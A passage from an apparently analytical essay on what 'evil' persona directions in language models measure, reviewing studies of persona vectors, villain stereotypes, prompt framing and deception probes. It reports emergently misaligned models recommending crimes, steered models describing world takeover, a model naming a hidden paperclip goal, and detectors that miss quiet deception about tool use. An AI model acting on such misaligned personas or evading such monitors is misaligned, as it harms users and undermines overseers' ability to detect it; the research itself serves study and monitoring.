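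This limitation would be tolerable for most traits, because friendly people, for example, generally talk in a friendly way. It is more serious for evil, because the definition in the prompts includes deceit and a competent deceiver sounds pleasant. The human raters had seen the whole story and knew what each character did. If the concept people share depends on that knowledge, a direction that follows speech captures only the part of the concept that shows in how characters talk.

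### Whether the ratings describe people or words

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised an older objection to data of this kind. Under their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate someone from memory fill the gaps by relying on similarities in meaning between words. A rater who remembers that a man was friendly will also mark him as generous, whether or not he was, because the two words seem alike. The correlations between traits would then reflect the raters' language rather than which behaviours actually occur together.

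Theodore Newcomb found this pattern in a study of thirty boys at a summer camp, published in 1931. Observers recorded what the boys did as it happened and rated the boys afterwards. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was only 0.08 in the records, but 0.92 in the later ratings.

Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed this kind of comparison. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, report the averages, though they dispute the conclusion. The pattern of correlations in ratings from memory correlated 0.75 with the similarity of the words, but the pattern in behaviour recorded on the spot correlated only 0.26.

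Romer and Revelle blamed the recording method. An observer who must tick the one category that best fits an action cannot record that it also partly fits others, so related behaviours look unrelated. They had eight graduate students read 32 short descriptions of invented men, such as Rick being self-confident at a meeting. Four students ticked the best-fitting trait out of eight for each description, and their immediate records matched the word meanings less well (0.40) than their later memories did (0.67). The other four rated every description on all eight traits, and the gap disappeared (0.71 for immediate records and 0.63 for memories).

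That is an effective criticism of the seven studies, but it does not show that the traits go together in real life. The experiment had four people in each group, and its "behaviour" consisted of sentences that already contained the trait adjectives. Semin and Greenslade's *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* proposed a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which the distortion affects trait adjectives but not words for particular behaviours. The quiz scales consist largely of trait adjectives.

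The shared-concept view is compatible with either side of this dispute, because people can share a concept that is mistaken. If raters fill in traits by association, then the human map is a map of those associations, and Qwen's directions agree with it. That would be a problem for users of an "evil" score, who want a high score to predict harmful conduct, because a correct map of what people associate with cruelty would not establish that the associations are true. Fiction makes the problem worse, because novelists and screenwriters create their characters from the same associations that viewers later use to rate them, and a character such as Little John has no independent record of everyday conduct to check the ratings against.

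### How far word meanings alone would go

Several studies have measured how much of a human trait map the wording of questionnaire items can reproduce. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents a software package for analysing questionnaires from their text, found a correlation of 0.46 across 1,225 pairs of items between the similarity of their texts, calculated without personality data, and how 874,434 people answered them. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) tested twelve models on German items. For every model, the further apart two items were in meaning, the more weakly people's answers to them were related.

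The 0.46 cannot be subtracted from Geng and colleagues' 0.765, because the 0.46 concerns questionnaire items and the 0.765 concerns fictional characters. It does show that wording can produce a substantial correlation. A third map, made from the similarity of the scale names alone, would be a control for showing how much the activations add. Geng and colleagues removed near-synonyms, which partly substitutes for this control, but words can be related in meaning without being near-synonyms.

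There is also evidence that models go beyond wording. The text similarities in *semanticfa* barely reflect opposition. Items that describe opposite ends of the same dimension were about as similar (0.58) as items from unrelated dimensions (0.57), while people's answers to the opposite items correlated negatively (−0.34 on average). Trait directions capture opposition better because they are computed by subtracting one end of a scale from the other. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), GPT-4o relied on the similarity of the statements to estimate how people's attitudes go together, but this had only a modest effect on how well it reproduced the human pattern. Some of what Geng and colleagues found therefore probably reflects more than similar wording, though how much more is unknown.

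### The moral map of fiction

The use of fictional characters can be defended. In *Archetypometrics*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues reduced 464 of the quiz's scales to six main dimensions and found that these cover the Big Five personality traits. They infer that fictional characters, "however outsized, reflect everyday people". This seems fair for ordinary traits. Fictional characters are also a practical choice, because few researchers could get millions of ratings of real murderers.

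One of the six dimensions, which runs from Angel to Demon, comes close to good and evil. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it explains 20.4% of the variance, second only to a dimension from Fool to Hero. Its angelic end is safe, pure, virtuous and humble, and its demonic end is dangerous, depraved, corrupt and arrogant. But a bomb-disposal officer can be arrogant and do dangerous work without being wicked, and many of the people who arranged deportations were neither dangerous to meet nor depraved in their private lives. *Ousiometrics* (2021) adds that hero and villain lie at right angles in these ratings rather than at opposite ends, so a character can be a good deal of both.

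Beauregard and colleagues also found that characters nearer the Demon end, male and female alike, tend to be rated as more masculine. They describe the stories as modern, Western and often Anglophone, and warn against generalising beyond that setting. A direction that matched these ratings perfectly would therefore match a particular audience's associations with wickedness, including some that hardly anyone would defend as part of the concept.

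A more general problem is the halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression affects every separate rating. Schimmack and Oishi (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, found a halo in American personality ratings strong enough to distort comparisons with Japan. The near-synonym check by Geng and colleagues may show a similar effect in the quiz data. It removed 15,297 pairs, which is possible only if at least 81 of the 385 scales belong to a single chain of very high correlations. Since English does not have 81 ways of saying the same thing about a person's character, it seems more likely that raters who dislike a character mark him down on many scales together.

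Geng and colleagues removed the competence axis from all the directions, and the maps still matched at 0.614. They don't report the match after removing the warmth axis, which is the one that matters for cruelty. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the model's cruel–kind direction matches people's judgments of cruelty in particular or mostly their judgments of unpleasantness.

### What the characters' names contributed

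Geng and colleagues stress that they built each direction separately and supplied no information about how the traits relate to one another. However, the role-play prompts can carry some of that information. To choose five cruel characters for the model to play, they took the five that people had rated most cruel, using the same ratings that make up the human map. The 385 scales needed 3,850 such roles, but only 877 different characters filled them, so the average character appeared more than four times. If people see the same characters as both cruel and vengeful, the model plays those characters for both scales, which makes the two directions more alike and brings part of the human map into the model's.

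Geng and colleagues compared prompts that named only the trait, only the character, or both, on the 220 scales for which all three kinds of prompt worked. The comparison gives some idea of the size of the effect.

| System prompt names | Usable scales, of 402 | Harmful end failed, of 54 morally loaded scales | Match with human map, 220 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 5 | 0.707 |
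| Character and trait | 385 | 0 | 0.775 |

Naming the character without the trait worked better than naming the trait, though the scenarios and the judge still targeted the trait in every case. This may be because a model plays Petyr Baelish more vividly than it plays "cunning", which gives a cleaner signal. But it is hard to call a direction the model's concept of cunning if it depends much on which cunning character the model was playing. Directions for the same scale built from different pairs of characters correlated at a median of 0.595, while directions for unrelated scales correlated at about zero. The trait therefore clearly contributes a lot to the direction, and the choice of character also contributes.

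The figure that best supports the shared-concept view is therefore 0.635, which was obtained without character names and is still far above chance. Unfortunately, it is also the least informative about evil, because the 220 scales exclude any whose harmful end failed under trait-only prompts. A third of the morally loaded scales failed in this way, so the cleanest test of whether the model's concept of character matches people's leaves out many of the traits closest to wickedness.

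### From a matching map to the meaning of one direction

Even if the maps matched perfectly, the "cruel" direction could still represent something other than cruelty, because a map shows only how directions relate to one another.

An imaginary model has three activations per token, for malice, hostile tone and knowledge. Its "cruel" direction is (2, 0, 0) and its "vengeful" direction is (2, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 4 / (2 × √5), or about 0.89. In a second model, the directions are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Their cosine similarity is also about 0.89, so the two models have identical similarity maps, even though the first model's directions respond to malice and the second's to hostile tone.

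A map of 385 scales is more likely than a map of two to reveal that a direction measures the wrong trait. If the set includes scales for manners, a "cruel" direction that tracked tone should end up too close to them, which should lower its score. The size of the drop depends on how differently people rate cruelty and bad manners, and a strong halo effect could make that difference slight. A sharper test would check whether the relations of the model's cruel–kind direction match those of the human cruel–kind scale better than those of grumpy–cheery or any other neighbour. The scores that Geng and colleagues report compare each scale in the model only with the same scale in human ratings.

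Their study also does not include the standard "evil" direction, which is the one in dispute. That direction contrasts an assistant told to be evil with one told to be kind and honest, whereas they contrasted characters from opposite ends of a scale. Someone would have to build the standard direction and locate it on the map, which would take little work now that the code and prompts are public.

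Geng and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They studied only one model, so they did not test their expectation that other systems will converge on the same axes. They also ran no causal test. The directions describe differences in the model's activations, but the study did not establish whether the model uses those differences when it generates text.

A model's description of its own character is a separate matter. Prama and colleagues asked 22 models to rate themselves on the quiz scales, then checked whether each model's ratings were related to one another in the same way as human ratings of fictional characters. The closed models matched the human pattern well, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.87, but Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.303. So the self-ratings were rather incoherent for a model from the family whose activations reproduce the human map. These findings are compatible if the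 map is part of the model's knowledge of characters. A direction drawn from that knowledge could be a fair measure of how cruel a text sounds to people but a poor guide to the dispositions of the model that wrote it.

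## The view that the direction captures the model's stereotype of a villain

To produce the "evil" answers behind a trait direction, a model writes what an evil character would say. Its training data presumably includes many such characters from novels, scripts and fan fiction, where villains tend to say openly that they are evil. The data includes less writing by people who did great harm, and few of those people called themselves evil. If the model imitates the type of villain most common in that data, the average of its answers will reflect a cruel, boastful and theatrical character. This would also help explain why Geng and colleagues' directions track how a character talks.

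Some model-written text fits this description closely. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes answers from a model with high activation along the evil persona vector. They include a wish for "domination", Hitler as a dinner guest, and the claim that "resistance is futile", the catchphrase of the Borg, the conquering cyborgs of *Star Trek*. Stock villain language can appear even when the prompt asks for plain writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B to write realistic stories about malice in a matter-of-fact tone, with no dramatic phrasing. In the sample they print, a woman plots against a trusting friend while "a sly smile crept onto her face".

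### A repertoire of characters

The theory behind this view is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). During pretraining, a language model has to predict text by and about a huge variety of people, so it learns to simulate them. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. The text users read is largely the model's prediction of what this character would write.

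On this account, a system prompt that calls for an evil assistant elicits other characters from the same repertoire, and the recipe subtracts one character from another. These characters can be stock ones. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought that was about to name a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, but an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk.

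Marks and colleagues also report that Chen and colleagues broke their evil vector down into finer components, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Of these three, only manipulation is in the definition that the prompts use. Insults and conspiracy theories sound more like what an unpleasant stranger would post on the internet than like part of a considered idea of evil.

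The persona selection model does not by itself support the stereotype view. The characters a model can simulate include real people as well as fictional ones, and a good novelist's murderer may be more realistic than most people's idea of a murderer. A model that can simulate subtle characters could in principle yield a subtle evil direction. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features learned later, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. They are also unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of an AI system's goal-directed behaviour. If a model had aims that belonged to no character, a direction built from characters might not capture them.

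### How early the villain appears

A model should need little text to learn a stock character, so a direction that captures one should appear early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for when an evil direction first appears, using 17 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They ran the recipe on each copy and steered that copy with the resulting direction. After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, the answers were incoherent. After 8.4 billion, the coherent answers were not evil enough to pass the judge's filter. After 12.6 billion, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the recipe gave a direction that raised the average evil score by 9.7 points out of 100. Random directions, and directions computed after shuffling the labels on the answers, had almost no effect.

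Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that evil saturates by about 12 billion tokens, and they call it "shallow and ubiquitous online". Judging by their scores, saturation seems to have taken a little longer. The effect was 8.7 points at 21 billion tokens and 20.4 points at 29 billion, then moved between about 10 and 20 points with no clear trend. Even 29 billion tokens is less than half a percent of pretraining. By comparison, a humour direction raised the humour score by only 5.3 points even at the end of pretraining.

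The early text is as crude as the stereotype view would predict. At 21 billion tokens, the steered model completed a sentence about how Alex, the man in the researchers' prompts, would deal with business competitors by writing that he killed them. When Alex found a security flaw in a major system, the model wrote that he created an army and took control of the world's economy. Without steering, the same model recommended taking steps to protect yourself.

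Directions from pretraining also have some effect on the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This supports the idea that post-training works with characters that already exist. The size of the effect depends heavily on when the direction was formed.

| Pretraining tokens before extraction | Rise in evil score, same checkpoint | Rise in evil score, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.69 | 0.09 |
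| 83.9 billion | 18.58 | 3.37 |
| 1.25 trillion | 16.55 | 1.02 |
| 5.93 trillion | 19.01 | 8.03 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | 16.47 | 11.30 |

All the effects in the right-hand column are statistically significant, but the earliest direction changes the assistant's score by less than a tenth of a point. A direction extracted from the assistant itself raises the score by 19.4 points, and the final pretraining direction has more than half that effect.

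The earliest direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final pretraining direction. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so these two have something in common. But the square of the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, and here that is only about 9%. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the early vectors as recognisably the same persona at an earlier stage of refinement, which seems too strong for evil. The stereotype of a villain who kills his competitors is clearly present early in pretraining, but there is little evidence that it remains unchanged in the finished assistant.

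The work was repeated on a second open model, Apertus-8B. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens of training, which is too late to show when the direction formed. The evil directions again had only modest effects on the finished assistant, 2.6 points for the one from the earliest checkpoint and 4.5 for the one from the last.

The evil and impolite directions also changed in parallel over OLMo's pretraining, judging by a two-dimensional plot that approximately preserves the distances between the vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two representations may be intertwined. A stock villain is rude, so we would expect this if the evil direction captured a stereotype. However, the two traits separated in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, cut the effect of the impolite direction from 38.1 points to 2.5, while the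 effect of the evil direction nearly doubled, from 16.5 to 32.3. If the evil direction had consisted mostly of rudeness, its effect should have fallen too.

### Which kinds of evil the model writes

To see what sort of evil goes into the directions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge model classify the answers used to compute them by Baumeister's four roots. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare throughout pretraining. Sadism became more common early on, when the direction was changing fastest. Apertus had a similar profile, and sadism became more common there too.

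The steered text partly matches the myth of pure evil. Idealists were rare, as the myth would suggest, and sadism increased, but egotism was also rare, even though it is part of the myth. The instrumental evil that dominated the text fits neither the myth nor the malicious definition in the prompts. It also bears little resemblance to real violence, if Baumeister, Smart and Boden are right that violence often results from threatened egotism.

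The prompts account for some of this profile, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge. A lost wallet full of cash invites theft, and a question about getting ahead quickly at work invites manipulation for gain. Neither gives the character an insult to avenge or a cause to serve. The prompts may also explain the growth of sadism. In the sample evil prompt, Alex takes satisfaction in the pain he causes, so the model may simply have become better at following that description.

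That prompt also gives Alex a "quiet malice" and compares his actions to calculated moves on a chessboard. Part of the stereotype in OLMo's answers may therefore come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rewrote the prompts.

The labels are uncertain. In a check against human annotation, the judge identified all six sadistic answers but missed three of the seven idealistic ones, so idealism could be nearly twice as common as the labeled rate. Only two answers in the check showed threatened egotism, too few to tell how well the judge detects it.

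### Schemers who shout

Post-trained models may produce crude villains for another reason. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene to continue. Another language model then deducted points for anything the character said, did or thought that didn't fit the profile.

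The models' average fidelity was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Maeve, a cunning queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a battle of wits with calculated smiles and subtle provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back in pieces. A direction computed from performances like Claude's would contain a lot of hostility and little scheming.

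That is a single scene, and the average differences are smaller. Among villains, the mean penalty was 3.54 for deceitful characters and 3.33 for cruel ones. The stereotype view predicts a higher penalty for deceitful villains, since cruelty is easier to show openly than deceit, but the difference is small. The mean penalty for loyal villains was higher still, at 3.74. Luke Russell's examples of evil people with admirable traits include loyal ones, and a model that relies on a stock villain might well play such characters badly. But there were only 23 loyal villains, and the models were also penalised heavily for loyal heroes.

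Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They note that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, do much worse at playing villains than at general conversation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after safety training, and developers do not usually train models against loyalty. Most of the drop in fidelity also occurred between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had more trouble with selfishness than with malice. Safety training also cannot fully explain crude villains, because the OLMo checkpoint that had Alex kill his competitors had not received any.

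If safety training does make a model portray villains too simply, its internal concept of a villain may be more accurate than its portrayal. The recipe records activations during the portrayal, so the direction would reflect the portrayal's flaws. It could then capture a stereotype even if the model's concept of evil were sophisticated. This would fit with the result for Michael Corleone, a quiet schemer whose lines produced one of the better matches between Geng and colleagues' directions and human ratings. Their prompts named characters, which may have led to a better portrayal than an instruction to be evil would have.

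### A villain nobody prompted

Unlike the villains described so far, the one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) appeared without anyone asking for it. It was a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also becomes malicious in unrelated conversations, and called this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

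Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions, in this case 64 out of 2.1 million. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The team ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features based on how much their activation had grown. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misaligned behaviour.

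The most powerful of the ten features usually responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer in the style of "a comically evil character", and Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. Of the other nine, six relate to sarcasm and three to fiction or first-person narrative. These features are probably the best evidence for the stereotype view, because no prompt had described a villain and the autoencoder had learned its features from the kind of text used in pretraining. A judge model helped select the ten features, but its definition of misalignment covered malice and illegal or unethical advice, not comedy.

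Some of the comedy may have come from the fine-tuning data. Advice that was meant to be obviously wrong was often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Models trained on it activated two of the sarcasm features, while models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. The toxic persona feature also responds to text that is less theatrical than its name suggests. One of the passages that activate it most is a transcript of two German airmen in the Second World War, who joke casually about firing at mansions and sound nothing like film villains.

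Fine-tuning also changed more than the villain features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen after fine-tuning. Many related to answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the feature that had fallen most brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, but suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore describes the villain features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

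Persona vectors presumably include both a shift toward the villain and a shift away from the assistant, so a text could get a higher "evil" score partly because it doesn't sound like helpful advice.

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much a villain character explains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models play many kinds of characters more crudely. When they answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when a question was repeated. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore turn many of a model's characters into caricatures, not only its villains.

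*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares emergently misaligned models with models prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to some questions than to others, in a regular pattern that the prompted models did not consistently show. The paper concludes that a general evil persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment. Since the extraction recipe relies on prompts, its direction may represent a prompted villain better than it represents a model that has become malicious through training.

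A similar dispute concerns causes. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the character explanation to hidden triggers and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that the evidence for this consists of projections onto persona vectors, without steering or removing the direction, and so shows only an association. It also distinguishes representing a villain from being disposed to act like one. A direction that predicts and changes behaviour supports the claim that the model represents a villain. To show the disposition, researchers would need evidence that the model carries something of the villain into situations it was never trained on.

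A villain stereotype could still be worth monitoring. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and if a model goes wrong by becoming a stock villain, a detector for stock villains should catch it. The toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' main experiments. It grew more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any misbehaviour appeared in their tests. It also grew more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But steering with the feature did not make GPT-4o more deceptive about its use of tools, so anyone relying on a villain detector should worry about missing quiet dishonesty of that sort.

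### Stereotypes and prototypes

People who think the direction captures a shared concept can accept much of this evidence, because human concepts also have typical examples. Most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but still count both as birds. Similarly, a model might have a sound concept of evil whose clearest example is a theatrical villain. The villain would then score higher than a cold official, and neither score would be a mistake. For people who believe strongly in pure evil, the villain may even be close to what "evil" means.

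Early formation is compatible with this reply. A model needs some idea of who is good and bad to predict almost any story, so a shared concept should be useful from the start. The sycophantic and impolite directions also first became extractable at 12.6 billion tokens, which suggests that the recipe only works once OLMo can write coherent sentences. The timing is therefore poor evidence that the concept of evil in particular is shallow. The crude text from that period is weak evidence too, since a model that has barely learned to write will write crudely about everything.

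The reply does not cover every case. A typical example can score higher than an unusual one, but something that merely resembles the typical example should not score higher than a real case. For example, a plastic robin should not score higher than a penguin on a measure of being a bird. If an actor's recital scores higher than quiet malice, the direction is following the villain's manner and does not measure evil, even if the villain is a prototype of evil.

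## The view that the direction captures the wording and framing of the prompts

A trait direction may mainly reflect the instructions used to elicit evil answers, rather than something the model had already learned about evil, as both earlier views assume. The model gives these answers because a system prompt calls for them, and another language model usually wrote that prompt. If different wording would have produced a different direction, the label "evil" describes what the researcher asked for rather than a concept inside the model.

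### What the opposed prompts change besides evil

Researchers who design steering methods largely accept that this problem exists. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a plain difference of means can pick up topic, writing style or length, and that some imbalance can remain even after researchers try to balance their texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also lists syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task.

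The example of the actor's recital included two such differences, role-play and hostile tone. There are at least two more when the model is an assistant. The evil prompt is an odd instruction, and following it means dropping the assistant's usual manner, just as following an instruction to talk like a pirate would. An assistant told to be evil is also often close to refusing, and the judge's filter keeps only the responses in which it complied.

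These last two differences, closeness to refusal and departure from the assistant, may be small. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared a persona vector with the refusal direction and found cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Cosines for random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero, so the relation is probably real. But squaring the cosines shows that only about 3% of the persona vector's squared length in Llama, and 8% in Qwen, lies along the refusal direction. The overlap with an axis for the model's ordinary assistant identity was smaller, at 1% to 2%.

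### How closely a direction follows its prompt

The most thorough test of the wording view concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then put identical task text inside each. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 difference-of-means directions in each of ten open models.

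Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 for directions from different pairs. A researcher who used one pair of framings and checked the result on new tasks would have thought the direction extremely stable.

The choice of framing could also reverse a conclusion. Noël scored four Qwen models of different sizes and correlated the scores with size. Depending on the framing, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and 21 of the 36 correlations were positive. Two earlier studies had found opposite trends, one with scores rising as models grow and the other with scores falling, and both results lie within this range. A ranking of models by how "evil" they are, based on one set of prompts, could change just as easily under a different framing.

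Noël averaged activations over the prompt, which includes the words of the framing, whereas the persona-vector recipe averages over the model's answer. This difference could make evaluation-awareness directions more sensitive to wording than an evil direction, although using only the prompt's last token gave a similar cosine of 0.352. Noël presents the result as a criticism of the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

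### Evil in three formats

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment for evil. They built their main directions by having a base model continue descriptions of Alex. For the final pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, they also built evil directions from dialogues in which Alex gives someone advice and from short stories about unnamed people. Both of these formats included a few finished examples to show the model what sort of behaviour to continue.

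Each pair of the three directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The printed figures, which compare directions filtered by two different judge models, are 0.47 for descriptions and dialogues, 0.48 for descriptions and stories, and 0.43 for dialogues and stories. Yet the directions also steered the model in one another's formats. The table gives the average evil score without steering and how much each direction raised it.

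| Source of the direction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (score out of 100) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the effect of the dialogue direction on stories (p = 0.064).

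If the directions mostly captured format, each should work best on its own format. In this table, the dialogue direction is the least effective of the four on dialogues, which counts against the wording view. But when Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment with another judge, the dialogue direction was the most effective on dialogues. In their second model, Apertus-8B, where the cosines were again below 0.5, each format responded most strongly to its own direction. So format probably influences steering somewhat, but not enough to stop a direction from working on other formats.

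The format also seems to have affected the kind of evil in the steered text, as classified by Baumeister's four roots. Instrumental evil was the most common with every direction. In OLMo, the description direction produced more threatened egotism, while the dialogue direction produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, the dialogue direction produced more sadism and threatened egotism. The difference between the formats was therefore not consistent across the two models.

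Moskvoretskii and colleagues' examples suggest that the formats differ in content, although the paper says they differ only in form. In one dialogue, Alex advises a friend who has learned a colleague's secret to use it when they want the colleague to feel scared or guilty. In another, he advises answering an anxious colleague coldly so that they stay nervous. Both are petty manipulation, whereas in the sample description Alex arranges other people's suffering and enjoys it. The low cosines may partly reflect the different ideas of evil that someone chose when preparing the prompts.

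Noise may have lowered the cosines too. The filter kept 72% of the generated answer pairs for descriptions, 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. An average over fewer answers is less precise, so two estimates of the same direction will agree less well.

Vectors for other behaviours also vary with the type of prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors computed from the same datasets with different types of prompt, and found cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. No type of prompt consistently gave the best steering. Datasets that gave effective vectors with one type of prompt usually did so with the others, with correlations above 0.8 in many cases. How well steering works therefore seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour, even when the vector depends on the prompt.

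### How much the three evil directions share

A cosine of 0.46, the average of the three printed figures, may look like weak agreement. A simple model helps to interpret it. Suppose that each direction, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a common part c, which is the same in every format, and a part u that is specific to its format. Suppose also that the format parts are perpendicular to c and to one another. The cosine between the directions from formats i and j is then

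vᵢ · vⱼ = (c + uᵢ) · (c + uⱼ) = ‖c‖²

because the other products are all zero. The whole direction has a squared length of 1, so a cosine of 0.46 means that the common part makes up 46% of the squared length and the format part makes up 54%.

The square of the cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, which here is only 21%. This is consistent with a common part that makes up 46% of each direction, because the dialogue direction also contains a format part of its own and so matches the common part only imperfectly. If we could observe the common part c directly, each direction would have a cosine of √0.46, or about 0.68, with it.

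The same calculation gives a common share of 37.5% for Noël's directions. Noël's own estimate is 27.3%, with 39.9% specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. The calculation gives a higher figure because some of the 36 directions share one framing, which raises the average cosine.

A cosine of 0.46 is too large to be due to chance, because two random directions with 3,584 components, as in Qwen 2.5-7B, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. This rules out the extreme version of the wording view, in which a new format would give an unrelated direction.

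But a random direction is an easy standard to beat. Campbell and Fiske would compare measurements of the same trait by different methods with measurements of different traits by the same method. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies sycophancy, built directions for several roles with a single procedure. In a Gemma model, the directions for a judge and a peacekeeper had a cosine of 0.65, higher than any of the three cosines between evil directions from different formats. The models and traits differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would compare the cosine between evil directions from different formats with the cosine between evil and impoliteness directions from the same format. If the second cosine were higher, the evil direction would have the same fault as the 1930s test of social intelligence.

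The 46% figure also doesn't measure how much of the direction represents evil. The common part contains anything that all three formats share, which could include malice, hostility or a villain's manner. The format parts could contain real varieties of evil that one format brings out.

The calculation suggests averaging over formats as a remedy. With three formats, the common part stays the same size, while the squared length of the format parts falls from 0.54 to 0.54/3, or 0.18. The common share of the average is then 0.46/0.64, or 72%, and with ten formats it would be 89%. The standard recipe already uses five pairs of prompts, but all five come from one definition and one writer, so any peculiarity of that writer may recur in each.

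Moskvoretskii and colleagues built a pooled direction, which steered no better overall than the description direction. But they pooled the answers instead of averaging the three directions, and descriptions supplied far more usable answers than dialogues did, so the pooled direction is probably weighted toward descriptions.

### Intent or instruction

Research on detecting deception has measured the influence of prompts more directly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a system prompt to be honest or deceptive, then inserted the same factual statement as its answer under either prompt. They trained a probe to identify the prompt from the activations over that statement. They left out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

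Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of system prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and tested how well each one separated honest from deceptive answers in other datasets. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
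| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. They argue that a new prompt can change the intention, for example from a white lie to an outright one, while new facts change only the topic. To test this, they made datasets for 16 kinds of deception. In 8 of the 16 cases, the probe built for that kind ranked among the top three on its own dataset, compared with about three cases expected by chance. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were also highly correlated (0.84 to 0.97), which would be surprising if each probe had learned only the wording of its own prompt.

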